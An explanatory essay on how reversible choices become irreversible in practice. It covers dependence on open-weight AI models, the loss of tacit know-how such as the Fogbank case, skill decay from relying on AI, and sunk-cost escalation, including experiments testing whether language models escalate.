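On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own computers.

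*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarised the warning as saying that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), however, the chairmen use "years" and "billions" for earlier foreign technology, such as network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. They write that replacing AI models "can take months of work".

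Congress first provided $1.9 billion to help American carriers remove the network equipment, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, and Congress did not authorise the rest until December 2024. By June 2026, carriers had certified removal for 53 of the 126 projects in the main group, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Carriers blamed the delays on the shortage of money, late supplies, too few workers and bad weather, most of which would not delay a software replacement.

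The most direct evidence for AI models comes from the delivery company DoorDash. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company told the committees it could take six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. This is one company's estimate, and it fits the mechanism. A model that only summarises documents is easy to swap, but a larger system may rely on how a particular model words or formats its answers, much as the payments program relied on the odd dates.

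The chairmen's better argument that removal would take longer is that models are hard to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside a product to customers who never learn where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. Removing every such model from the American economy could take far longer than removing a known one from DoorDash, but nobody has measured how long. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, so that buyers would at least know what they had to replace.

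## How disused skills and unwritten know-how are lost

An organisation may know exactly what it has to replace and still have nobody who can do the old work. On day 28 of its plan, the benefits office moved the old system's staff to other jobs, and it could have moved them back in 4 staff-days. Two years later the transfer itself would be just as easy, but some of the staff would have left and the others would no longer remember which error messages they could ignore. No manager could have caught this by checking each step, because the office lost the skill during a period when it took no steps.

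Some of what the staff knew was *tacit knowledge*, know-how that its holders cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two sociologists of technology, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Explicit knowledge can reach people through documents, even if they have never met the author. A recipe is explicit, but a baker's feel for when the dough is ready is mostly tacit. People pass on tacit knowledge largely by working side by side, so a trade can lose it within a generation even if every document survives.

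### Remaking a secret warhead material

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989, and in the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make Fogbank again so it could refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles.

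By then most of the people who had worked on the original process were gone. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, reports that the NNSA reconstructed the process from historical records and had to build a new plant. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that the engineers had a tentative process in March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency made Fogbank a top priority in September 2007. It was producing usable material by 2008 and finished the first refurbished warhead that September, a year late.

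The trouble came from an impurity that the original purification process had left in the material. It slightly altered the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Nobody in the 1980s had documented the impurity's role, tested for it or controlled its amount. The new plant purified its ingredients better, which left too little of the impurity and made the product worse. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much the process needed and added it in a separate step.

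Strictly speaking, this was not tacit knowledge, because the original workers didn't have it either. They couldn't have explained what the impurity did even if they had stayed at Oak Ridge for another twenty years. The knowledge was in the working plant, much as the odd end date of 00/00 was in the claims file, and was lost with it.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the cost of the production problems at $69 million and the delay at a year or more. Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. The NNSA had recognised that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities, and had planned to build the new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant that still existed and consider a substitute material. It then opened the plant about a year late, did not use the pilot plant as intended and left the substitute until late. GAO concluded that the agency might have avoided the delays and extra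 cost by following its plan.

The NNSA said it had never lost the recipe for Fogbank (its reply is reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009). It acknowledged that retirements had "further complicated" the work, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The denial is compatible with the story of the impurity, since the agency could have kept the whole recipe and still failed to make the material.

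Fogbank is therefore also an example of a successful restart, and the engineers ended up understanding the material better than its inventors had. They had records, money, a pilot plant and help from national laboratories, yet their first process still failed its tests. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by a disarmament campaign group, makes the restart sound too easy when it says that all it took was some emphasis on restoring production.

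Better records would probably have helped. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings from Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores still in the American stockpile. Such records can't include a fact that nobody knew at the time, but a later engineer might discover it from the old measurements.

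### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995, before anyone tried to remake Fogbank, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. This is usually thought impossible because the physics is in textbooks, but they said a bomb also takes skills that designers and engineers learn on the job. If everyone stopped designing and building bombs for long enough, those skills would be lost, and a state that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it. The essay is also a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

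Part of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They write in The Independent that the project's physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicist Eugene Wigner even advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

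Later atomic bomb programmes were not much quicker than the first, although their scientists knew that a bomb would work. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. If written knowledge were enough, the second and third countries to build a bomb should have found it much easier.

Another explanation for the slow pace is that a country has to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however much its designers know. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal, Dennis asks how essential tacit knowledge is and begins by listing many other requirements, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power and money. A state that lacks these can't build a bomb even with experienced designers.

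An experiment in the 1960s also counts against the argument. Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable. But they never had to build it, so the experiment did not test the machining and assembly skills that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

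Fogbank supports both sides of the argument. It shows that a state can lose the ability to make part of a weapon it designed itself, and that the written process may not be enough to get it back. But recovering it took only a few years and, by the standards of nuclear weapons, a modest sum. A country that had abolished its weapons decades earlier would have fewer experts, but it might have better computers and instruments. Lost skills would make disarmament harder to reverse, though not impossible, and nobody can estimate well how much harder.

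In nuclear disarmament, the people involved would want the loss of know-how to be permanent, because a treaty would be safer if its signatories no longer knew how to build the weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a nuclear weapons complex for good, along with the break-up of its materials, institutions and shared meanings.

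### How fast a factory forgets

A restart shows how much know-how an organisation has lost, but not how quickly. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard measured the speed of loss in a factory that never closed, using the hours of labour Lockheed put into each TriStar airliner in the 1970s and early 1980s.

Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours per plane as they build more of them. At Lockheed the hours fell at first, then rose again after the company cut its rate of production in the middle of the 1970s. An ordinary learning curve can't produce this, because it counts all the planes a company has ever built, and that number never goes down. Benkard let experience wear off:

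Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is the company's useful experience in month t, qₜ₋₁ is the number of planes it built in the month before, and δ is the share of old experience that survives a month. He estimated δ at about 0.96. At that rate, a factory that built no planes would keep roughly 61% of its experience after one year and about 37% after two.

The effect of this loss on costs depends on how steep the learning curve is. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per plane by 20%, an invented but typical figure. A factory with 37% of its former experience would then need about 37% more hours for its next plane. Lockheed's loss of experience was expensive, but it wouldn't have prevented a restart, and the hours per plane would have fallen again as production resumed.

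Benkard could observe labour hours but not what workers knew, so his estimate covers everything that made experience less useful. Much of it was probably turnover. A worker whom Lockheed laid off might still remember the job but be working elsewhere. A company can reverse that kind of loss by rehiring the worker, whereas someone who has lost the skill needs time to practise.

### What happens to people who work with AI

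In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that individual doctors' skills can decline within months. The researchers studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Afterwards, doctors used it in some examinations but not in others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared the later examinations done without AI with those from before the software arrived. Nineteen experienced doctors took part.

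| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the software caused the whole fall, these doctors, when working without it, missed adenomas in about one patient in seventeen that they would have found before it arrived.

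It may not have caused the whole fall. The study had no comparison group of centres that never had the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The patients were different people in the two periods, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences could remain. The centres were also much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and doctors find less when they are tired.

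Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They might have got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, and that habit could wear off in a week. To find out, researchers would have to take the software away and follow the same doctors for some months, which this study did not do.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students to practise mathematics with only their books and notes, with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that would answer anything, or with a version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of solutions. After each of four 90-minute sessions, the students took an exam without help.

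Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with books and notes, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the hinting version did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. So access to AI did not always harm learning, but it did when students could get the answer without working it out.

A smaller trial found a similar effect among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers write code with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, and those without it averaged 67%. Both experiments tested people on something new, so they show that people who rely on AI may learn less, but not whether experts forget what they once knew.

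Recovering lost skills looks more hopeful than preventing their loss. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for skill loss "convergent rather than conclusive" and cite a century of memory research showing that relearning is much faster than learning for the first time. They expect the same of skills that people hand to AI. They worry about timing, because a clerk can take a month to relearn a procedure, but a pilot whose automation has just failed has no time to relearn how to fly without it.

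### A model in which reliance feeds on itself

In practice, people choose how much help they get, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Someone whose skill is slipping has a reason to ask for more. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

A person's skill at some kind of task is θ, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance. The person hands a share p of the tasks to an AI with skill θₐ. Skill changes at the rate

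dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn most when they still make large errors. The term Δpθ represents decay, which grows with the share of tasks a person hands over (p) and with how much skill they have to lose (θ). Δ sets the strength of decay, and the factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

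Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The two squares measure how badly the person and the AI perform. When the AI performs better, the bracket is positive and the person delegates more; otherwise, when the person performs better, delegation falls. κ sets how quickly the person reacts.

If an AI has skill 0.5 and the decay strength is 2, a person who also has skill 0.5 and delegates exactly one third of the tasks will stay at those levels. Learning (⅔ × ½) and decay (2 × ⅓ × ½) cancel, and because the person and the AI are equally good, there is no reason to delegate more or less. But this balance is an unstable one, called a saddle point. A boundary runs through it, and people who start on different sides end up with very different levels of skill and delegation.

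Suppose the person starts with skill 0.5 and delegates 36% of the tasks, slightly more than a third. Decay (0.36) exceeds learning (0.32), and the person's skill falls a little below the AI's. Because the AI now performs better, the person delegates more, practises less and loses more skill. Eventually skill approaches 0 and delegation approaches 100%. If the person starts by delegating 30%, the same loop runs in the opposite direction. Learning (0.35) exceeds decay (0.30), so the person overtakes the AI and gradually stops using it.

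The loop depends on the person being able to adjust the share. If the share is fixed, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level.

| Share delegated at the start, with skill 0.5 | Final skill if the share stays fixed | Final skill if the person adjusts it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.54 | 1 |
| 36% | 0.47 | 0 |

A difference of six percentage points in delegation has little effect in the middle column but determines the outcome in the last, which is a clear case of path dependence. Checking each step separately would not catch the problem, because handing over one more task is easy to undo and, once the person has fallen behind the AI, improves that day's result.

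A better AI makes this loss of skill more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8 and decay is as before, a person as skilled as the AI can delegate only 11% of the tasks before passing the tipping point, instead of a third. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never raises the share of tasks that a person of any given skill can safely delegate.

None of these numbers describes real people, because Huang and Vishnoi chose the equations for their general behaviour and did not fit them to data. They explain how to estimate the quantities from records of repeated tasks, but illustrate this only with made-up data. They also tried several variants, including one with two skills and one in which people learn by studying the AI's answers. The split into two outcomes persisted, though in some variants only simulations support it. People who learned from the AI's answers still ended up dependent,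 but kept some skill.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with adjustable delegation than without any AI. The proof depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually reaches perfect skill. Where an AI is better than any human can become, a person who delegated everything would continue to get better results than one who practised. The lost skill would then matter only if the AI failed or somebody had to check its work.

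The low-skill outcome is also reversible in the strict sense. Without the AI, skill grows again under the equations from any level above zero, though slowly at first. But while the AI is available and performs better, the person has no reason to resume practising, so the outcome is de facto irreversible because of a lack of will.

### A claimed point of no return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much stronger claim. They argue that human skill collapses once AI passes about 85% of full capability, and that the collapse is nearly irreversible. Their equation for skill resembles Huang and Vishnoi's:

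dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is skill, D is the share of tasks delegated, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The constant ε, set at 0.01, means that people can relearn even from zero skill. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H, and when other people delegate, which creates social pressure to do the same.

The threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. With K below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. The figure of 0.85 depends partly on where the simulated people started, with an average skill of about 0.8 and a tenth of their tasks delegated. According to the paper's supplement, a population that starts with skill 0.95 and 2% delegation keeps nearly all its skill for every K below 1, at least in the equations without random noise.

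Park and colleagues argue that the threshold matters now. They divided AI scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores and averaged the ratios. By this measure, GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023. They call such figures upper bounds because models may do worse at work than on tests.

Park and colleagues based their rates of forgetting on very little evidence. They took one observed decline from each of four fields and calculated the rate that would produce it, using the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

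| Group | Observed decline | Time | Calculated rate of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students using a chatbot | 17% lower exam scores | 4 sessions | 4.7% per session |
| Colonoscopy doctors | 21% fewer examinations with a find | 12 weeks | 2.0% per week |
| Drivers using GPS | about 30%, inferred from a correlation | 36 months | 1.0% per month |
| Airline pilots | 38% failed basic awareness tasks | 240 months | 0.2% per month |

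A curve of this kind can always be drawn through a single point, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the equation, as Park and colleagues admit. The observations also measure different things. The Turkish students scored lower than other students, not lower than they had before, so their 17% is a shortfall in learning rather than forgetting. The 38% for pilots is the share who failed a test, which need not equal the average pilot's loss of ability.

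Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as a measure of the share of thinking its students delegated. With three fitted parameters, the model explained 94.6% of the variation in the 102 scores.

A model that gets each country's general level right will score well, because countries differ from each other far more than any of them changes in twenty years. The equation also needs a starting skill for every country, and the count of three does not include these. Internet use is a poor stand-in for delegating mathematics, and the survey ended before students had chatbots like ChatGPT. The timing of the decline is also a problem, because the average for the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that runs the survey, fell by 11 points from 2003 to 2018 and by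 17 from 2018 to 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that the scores cannot establish a cause and call the threshold a hypothesis.

The claim of near-irreversibility conflicts with the paper's equation. The paper variously puts the time to recover from almost no skill at about 78 time units, about 2,000 units and "centuries". Under the equation, with standard values and no delegation, skill takes about 78 units to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. Under full delegation, it takes about 130 units to fall by the same amount. Relearning is therefore faster than forgetting, which agrees with the memory research that Margondai and colleagues describe. The 2,000-unit figure seems to come from assuming that people keep learning at their slow initial rate.

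A whole society might still not recover, because its last experts could die and leave nobody to teach the skill. But the equation represents such a loss of teachers and tacit knowledge, like the one at Oak Ridge, only through the value chosen for ε.

### How much unaided practice would be enough

Both papers recommend that people regularly work without AI. Park and colleagues simulated a rule that reserves a fixed share of tasks for unaided work, with an AI at K = 0.90:

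| Share of tasks reserved | Final skill |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

In the simulation, people who worked without AI one day in five kept 92% more skill than those with no such rule, but their skill still fell from about 0.8 to 0.31. Even two days in five left them with only about half of full skill. Random AI failures had a similar effect, since they also forced people to do the work. When the AI failed in a quarter of all time steps, skill ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13.

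Huang and Vishnoi write that early practice can move a learner to the safe side of the boundary and that keeping opportunities to practise should help, but they did not model a practice schedule. Their formula for a fixed share of unaided tasks gives an idea of how much practice is needed. With a decay strength of 2, somebody who does 20% of tasks unaided ends with a skill of 0.11, and keeping a skill of 0.8 would require doing 89% of them unaided. A hospital could not use either model to set a schedule, since neither has reliable values, but under both models a token amount of practice might not be enough.

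Huang and Vishnoi did model three other remedies. People could cut their reliance faster whenever they do better than the AI, teachers could penalise detected AI-generated work, or each delegated task could come with a deterrent, such as an extra form or a reminder of what the person stands to lose. In the earlier example, a deterrent of 0.11 on their scale would make an AI with skill 0.5 as attractive as one with skill 0.4. The person who began by delegating 36% would then end with full skill instead of none. Unlike a quota, such a deterrent does not require anyone to do a particular task by hand.

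What people practise may matter as much as how often they practise. In the research that Park and colleagues cite, pilots had largely kept their ability to handle the controls. They had lost more of the mental skills that the automation had taken over completely, such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low, but a pilot who steers by hand while the computer navigates gets little practice at those mental skills.

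## Sunk costs and escalating commitment

An organisation may continue with a change even when it still has the records, skills and money to reverse it. On day 28, the benefits office could have returned to its old system with 20 staff-days of work. Even if the director had already known that the new system was miscalculating payments, they might have approved the next step because stopping would have meant that four weeks of work had been for nothing.

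A *sunk cost* is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't get back. Economists say it should not affect the next decision, because it stays the same whatever the person does. The *sunk cost effect* is people's tendency to continue with something because of what they have already spent on it. *Escalation of commitment* is the broader tendency to put more into a failing course of action, whatever the reason. Either can make a reversible plan irreversible in practice, because nobody is willing to reverse it.

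### Why people carry on

One proposed cause of escalating commitment is self-justification. Someone who chose a failing project can put off admitting the mistake by investing more. If this is the main cause, a successor who did not choose the project should find it much easier to stop.

Another explanation comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that losses weigh more than equal gains (loss aversion), and that each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, apply it to a football fan deciding whether to go to a game in a snowstorm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing x dollars feels as bad as √x, that the storm is as unpleasant as losing $9, and that the game gives 3 units of pleasure. A fan with a free ticket is indifferent, because going is worth 3 − √9 =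 0, the same as staying home. A fan who paid $16 feels −√16 = −4 at home but 3 − √(16 + 9) = −2 at the game, and so goes. Stopping also turns a possible loss into a certain one, which people find especially unpleasant.

People also try to avoid waste, even when doing so makes no difference to what they get. Arkes and Blumer asked 89 students to imagine that they had bought two identical ready meals, one for $3 and one for $5, and had to throw one away. Most had no preference about which to eat, but 21 chose the $5 meal and only two chose the $3 meal. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced the results of two of three studies. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

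A manager who privately accepts that a project has failed may continue it to protect a reputation. And an organisation can carry on even if nobody in it is attached to the project, because it has already assigned staff, signed contracts and put the project in next year's budget. (People who benefit from a programme may also defend it.)

### Staw's investment experiment

The organisational researcher Barry Staw tested self-justification in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (working paper 1974, journal article 1976). He asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at a company whose profits were falling. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. After seeing five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, the students divided another $20 million between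 the two.

Students who had chosen a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13.1 million on average. In the other three groups, the division that got the first investment received an average of between $8.4 million and $9.4 million. So bad results led to much larger investments only when the students had chosen the division themselves.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated the condition in which students had chosen the failing division, and found no escalation. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers ran the experiment in Polish with 365 people and reported in *Economics and Business Review* (2021) that participants gave more to the division that had done well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The researchers left out one part of Staw's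 procedure, in which students who made the first choice had to justify it briefly. That step might matter if people escalate to justify themselves.

Other results fall in between. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw, and the entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's online record of replications lists a 2022 attempt as mixed. Martens and Orzen (2021) used the methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* and found that people reacted differently to bad news if it involved a financial loss and they had made the first investment.

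The published research as a whole is more favourable. In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 160 studies. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* (Jackson, Howes and colleagues, 2018) summarises its findings. People escalated more when they had already spent more money or time, were responsible for the first decision, felt confident or expected to regret stopping. A threat to the decision-maker's ego was one of the strongest predictors. But if journals were more willing to publish experiments that found escalation, the pooled effects would be too large.

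### Theatre tickets and a radar-proof plane

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending on real customers. They randomly varied the price for the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre in 1982, then counted the tickets these people used, excluding six who had bought as couples.

| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used per buyer, first five plays | Tickets used per buyer, last five plays |
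|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who paid full price for season tickets to a series of plays used about a quarter more of them in the first half of the season than people who got the same tickets at a discount. This famous result is fairly weak evidence for a sunk cost effect. The discount had no significant effect over the whole season, and the differences in the first half were significant only in one-sided tests. Buyers who saved $7 also used about as many tickets as those who saved $2, though their sunk cost was much smaller, so perhaps any discount made the plays seem less desirable.

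The effect was much larger in a questionnaire. Arkes and Blumer told students that they ran a company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the remaining money to finish. Of 60 students told instead that the company had not started and would need $1 million to build the plane, only 10 would go ahead. Students told they had already invested also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% against 34%. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, still found the effect when they told people the exact chance of success, so it doesn't require that optimism.

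Results are mixed when the stakes are real. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the lottery they had worked for. The endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it, accounted for about a third of this effect. But Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical questions and the reverse in their actual behaviour. The evidence is therefore good that past spending changes people's answers to hypothetical questions, weaker that it changes what they do, and weakest for Staw's claim about personal responsibility.

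### When continuing is right

A decision-maker should continue if

value of finishing − cost still to pay > value of the best alternative

The amount already spent does not appear in this rule, but it can affect the other terms.

Suppose the benefits office is writing its own payments program. It has spent 900 staff-days and needs 100 more, and the finished program would save 300 staff-days over its lifetime. The office should finish, because doing so would save a net 200 staff-days compared with stopping. It would not have started if it had known that it would spend 1,000 staff-days to save 300, but it can't recover the 900 it has already spent.

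Suppose a supplier offers a program that would save the same 300 staff-days and take only 40 to install. Buying it would gain 260 staff-days, compared with 200 for finishing. Anyone who still wants to finish because the office has "already put in 900" is relying only on the sunk cost.

A loss of reputation can change the answer again. If other agencies had planned around the office's own program and would trust the office less after a cancellation, the office might have to spend 70 more staff-days on future negotiations. Buying would then gain only 190 staff-days, and finishing the program would be the better choice.

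The harm has to fall on the office, though. If cancelling would hurt only the director's career, continuing may be sensible for the director but bad for everyone else. In 1989, Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut proposed that a manager who knows more about a project than the employer does may continue it because cancelling would reveal the manager's poor judgement. Teaching the manager about sunk costs would not help, because the manager has not made a mistake in reasoning.

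Past spending can also help predict how much more is needed. Someone who has waited 15 minutes for a bus that reliably runs every 20 has at most five minutes left, so the time already spent is a good reason to keep waiting. After 40 minutes, the wait suggests that the bus isn't coming. Similarly, if the office had expected its program to take 500 staff-days, the 900 it has spent are a reason to doubt the estimate that 100 more will finish it. If the program needs another 350, finishing it would lose 50 staff-days.

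### Many small approvals

Most experiments test a single decision, but real projects require repeated decisions about whether to continue. Suppose the office's programmers say every three months that they need 100 more staff-days to finish. Each time, the manager compares 100 with a saving of 300 and approves. After five approvals, the office has used another 500 staff-days and still has no program. The manager ignored sunk costs every time, as economists recommend, and each decision was right given the forecast. The mistake was to believe the fifth forecast after four identical ones had proved wrong.

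Jackson and colleagues turned the radar-proof plane scenario into a series of this kind for 110 students. The students first invested between $5 million and $10 million. They then learned up to four times that the plane was not ready, and each time chose whether to abandon it or pay again. Someone who paid every time would spend between $15 million and $32 million in total, but would never have to approve more than $10 million at once.

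The estimated share who continued fell from about 98% at the first of these later decisions to 68% at the fourth. As they went on, the students grew angrier and less confident. People did stop in response to bad news, but only gradually. Earlier experiments found different patterns after the first extra payment. Jackson and colleagues describe one in which investment fell and then rose again, and another in which it declined over ten decisions.

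In these experiments, nobody could rewrite the forecasts or choose who would review them. In an organisation, the people who review the fifth request have often approved the fourth. Each approval gives them another decision to defend, and they may also decide which figures the next review will include.

Escalating commitment can be very expensive. The Long Island Lighting Company planned the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965 at an estimated $70 million. According to *Vicarious Entrapment*, the company spent more than $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially. Regulatory setbacks contributed, so escalation doesn't explain the whole increase.

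### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

Knowing about sunk costs may not be enough to stop people from being influenced by them. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a $100 trip and a $50 trip they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had studied economics.

A stopping rule, agreed before anyone has much to defend, sets the conditions for ending a project. With a fixed limit of 950 staff-days, the office would have abandoned a program that needed only 50 more and would save 300. A rule to stop if the estimate of remaining work had not fallen after two reviews would have ended the series of identical forecasts early.

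A milder version requires people to reconsider at a set point but doesn't commit them to stopping. *Planning to Deliberate Thoroughly* (Doerflinger et al., 2017) reports three experiments on this, one based on an investment task like Staw's and two on poker. Participants who had planned to deliberate at a critical moment were less likely to stick to a failing course. This is encouraging, but a project manager, unlike a poker player, usually has to persuade others before quitting.

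Another remedy is to give later decisions to someone who did not make the first. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan) tested this in a working organisation instead of a classroom and found conditional support. It found no support for another suggestion, that reducing the risks of a project's failure would also reduce escalation.

A new manager can take on the previous manager's commitment to a project. *Vicarious Entrapment* describes how people can escalate a decision that someone else made when they identify with that person. Białek and colleagues describe a related finding that people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A new manager may also lack the unwritten knowledge needed to judge whether the project can recover.

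Researchers once hoped that judging managers on how they make decisions, instead of on the results, would reduce escalating commitment. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication attempt, from 2021, which failed even though it followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible.

### Whether language models escalate

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how much of the $20 million went, on average, to the division that had received the first investment.

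| Who chose the division | How it did | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | $13.1 million | $4.7 million |
| The participant | Well | $9.2 million | $14.4 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $9.4 million | $5.2 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $8.4 million | $14.2 million |

The model moved money away from a failing division, and did so slightly more when it had chosen the division itself. But Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 99.2% of trials when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, and in 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. These figures need caution because the paper puts the consumer division's average share of the money at 46% in one arrangement, 99% in the other and 49% overall, which is impossible for two groups of almost equal size.

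In a further test, the prompt told o4-mini to play a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, and was paying for a child's college education. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. It may only have been playing the part well, since an executive with those stock options would have a selfish reason to do the same. Barkett and colleagues also did not test the same prompt without the personal pressures.

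*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The experiment's twelve versions, with 160 responses each, varied the subject of the question, whether the prompt named the effect and how agreeable a character the model was playing. The measured effect was zero in nine versions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. However, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. The models and tasks differed, so these results don't establish a general tendency either way.

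These tests all describe past spending in a prompt, whereas a working agent has its own failed attempts in its context. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to this by giving search agents prepared records of failed searches. The agents are built on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3-Next, and the paper compares how often they switch strategy after records of different lengths. It also includes records of neutral documents, because a long record of any kind might make an agent less likely to change course.

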